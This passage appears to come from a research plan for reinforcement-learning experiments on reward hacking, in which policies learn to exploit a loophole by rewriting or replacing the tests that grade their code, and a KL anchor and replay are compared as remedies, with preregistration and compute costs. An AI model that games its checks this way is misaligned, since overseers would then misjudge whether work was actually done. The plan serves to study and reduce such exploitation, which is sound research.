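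Each run should save a checkpoint when its KL divergence on a fixed set of held-out prompts first passes 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 7 nats. It should also save checkpoints at regular intervals, since a strongly anchored run may never reach the higher values. Seven nats is about the divergence of a policy that always exploits. The unanchored runs also need the reference model loaded so that their KL can be measured. Every checkpoint is then tested twice on the same new problems, once with the loophole open and once with it closed.

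The experimenter should begin with the ten runs that use neither method. Qwen3-4B may forget too little for the retention arms to matter, since in earlier unanchored runs it solved more problems after training than before. If, with the loophole closed, its skill never falls below the starting level in either column, retention can explain little in this environment. It would then be better to run the replay arms on the models from *From Rebound to Remedy*, which solved almost nothing once they could no longer rewrite their tests.

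### Fixing the analysis in advance

With eight conditions, many checkpoints and several measures, some comparison will look striking by chance, so the experimenter should publish the analysis plan before the main runs. Zhang, for example, preregistered the comparison of lenient and strict programming tests.

The main comparison should be between replay alone and replay with the anchor, both with the loophole open, because this is the cleanest test of suppression. A run could count as exploiting if more than half of its final outputs use the loophole, and Fisher's exact test could then compare the number of exploiting runs in each condition.

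The second comparison measures retention. It compares skill with the loophole closed between the arm with only the anchor and the arm with neither method. The third compares the same two arms' exploit rates at equal KL, using only the range of KL that both reach.

The interaction contrast in true reward should come last because it is likely to be imprecise. Ackermann and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.8 points across seeds in the 0.5B GSM8K runs with a judge. With a standard deviation of 3 points and five runs per condition, the contrast has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. The contrast may also be small in the LeetCode experiment. With the loophole open, the anchored policy never exploited it, but its solve rate was still 4.7 points lower than the unanchored policy's. The contrast would be positive only if the anchor lowered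 the solve rate by more than that with the loophole closed.

The plan should also define a collapsed run, for instance as one whose training reward falls below its starting level, and require researchers to report such runs instead of replacing them. It should fix the learning rate, the length of training and the rule for labelling exploits, including how to count correct programs that also replace the tests.

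### Cost and what to drop first

A run in the LeetCode environment reportedly takes about three hours on four H200 GPUs, or about 12 GPU-hours. Other small experiments use a similar amount of compute. For example, one of Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs with a judge took 84 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 11 GPU-hours. Forty LeetCode runs would take 480 GPU-hours and cost $1,440 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

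Choosing β and the replay weight might add six pilot runs, or 72 GPU-hours, to the total. Replay doubled InstructGPT's training time, and if it did so here, the 20 runs with replay would add 240 GPU-hours. The increase should be smaller, because generating answers takes most of the time and replay does not require it. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics runs, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. The largest increase would come from training for longer to see whether the anchor only delays the exploit. Doubling the length of every run would bring the total to 960 GPU-hours.

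If money is short, the conditions to drop first are those with replay and the loophole closed:

| Conditions kept | Runs | GPU-hours | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 40 | 480 | Nothing |
| All but the closed condition with both methods | 35 | 420 | Whether the anchor and replay together slow learning |
| Also without the closed condition with replay alone | 30 | 360 | How replay changes skill when there is no exploit, apart from a rough answer from the pilot runs |
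| Anchor and neither method, loophole open and closed | 20 | 240 | Whether the anchor reduces exploits directly or by preserving skill |
| Anchor and neither method, loophole open | 10 | 120 | Also, how much the anchor would help or harm without a loophole |

The 30-run version is the best use of compute because it keeps the main comparison and both unanchored conditions. Dropping seeds instead would be a mistake. Three runs of all eight conditions would take 288 GPU-hours, only 72 fewer than the 30-run version, and even if every run in one arm scored higher than every run in another, the difference could be due to chance.
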